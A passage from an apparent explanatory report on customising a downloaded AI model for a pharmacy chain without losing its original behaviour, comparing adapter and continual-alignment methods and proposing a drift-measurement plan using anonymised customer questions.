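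Signe Talla and colleagues also extended Gemma-2B, whose training data they didn't have. After the model learned French, its average score on English benchmarks was 53.3, compared with 53.2 before and 51.2 with LoRA. Its French score rose from 44.6 to 48.2, compared with 44.9 with LoRA. The English score fell a little after the model learned each of the other three languages, with the largest drop, to 51.5, for Slovak.

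The chain could train its adapter on the same principle, with everyday questions as the proxy text. It would have to use equal weights, because otherwise even an adapter that outputs zero would change the original answers. The adapter would also have to output only the change, unlike the one in Q-Adapter's printed code.

Recognising when to keep the original behaviour is probably harder for preferences than for languages. French looks different from English from the first word, but a single customer message can need both the original behaviour and the new one. If a customer asks how to store eye drops and whether they are safe with another medicine, the model should answer the first question as it did originally and apply the new caution to the second.

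### What each approach requires

All of these methods need access to the model's weights, but they differ in what data they use and what the customiser has to store or run.

| Method | Data beyond the new preferences | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Adapter | None | Two runs of the network per generated token |
| BAPO | One original answer per training prompt | The original model's probabilities for those answers |
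| Training on own answers | Fresh answers throughout training | A way to score them |
| ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT | The other stage's training data | Alternating between two losses |
| CPO | None | A record of the weights that earlier rounds changed most |
| LifeAlign | A sample of earlier preference pairs | Copies of earlier adapter updates |
| Neutral residues | Ideally about 10% text like the original data | Extra blocks, adding 20% to the model's size |

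The chain lacks the developer's data, but its own customers' questions may serve better. After removing personal details, it could have the downloaded assistant answer a sample of these questions, then train the customised model to stay close to those answers wherever the pharmacists want no change. It should keep a second sample out of training to measure the remaining drift.

Even a large random sample can miss rare topics. If one question in 10,000 concerns a particular rare medicine, a random sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no such question. The chain would do better to pick some questions deliberately, starting with those where a wrong answer could do the most harm.
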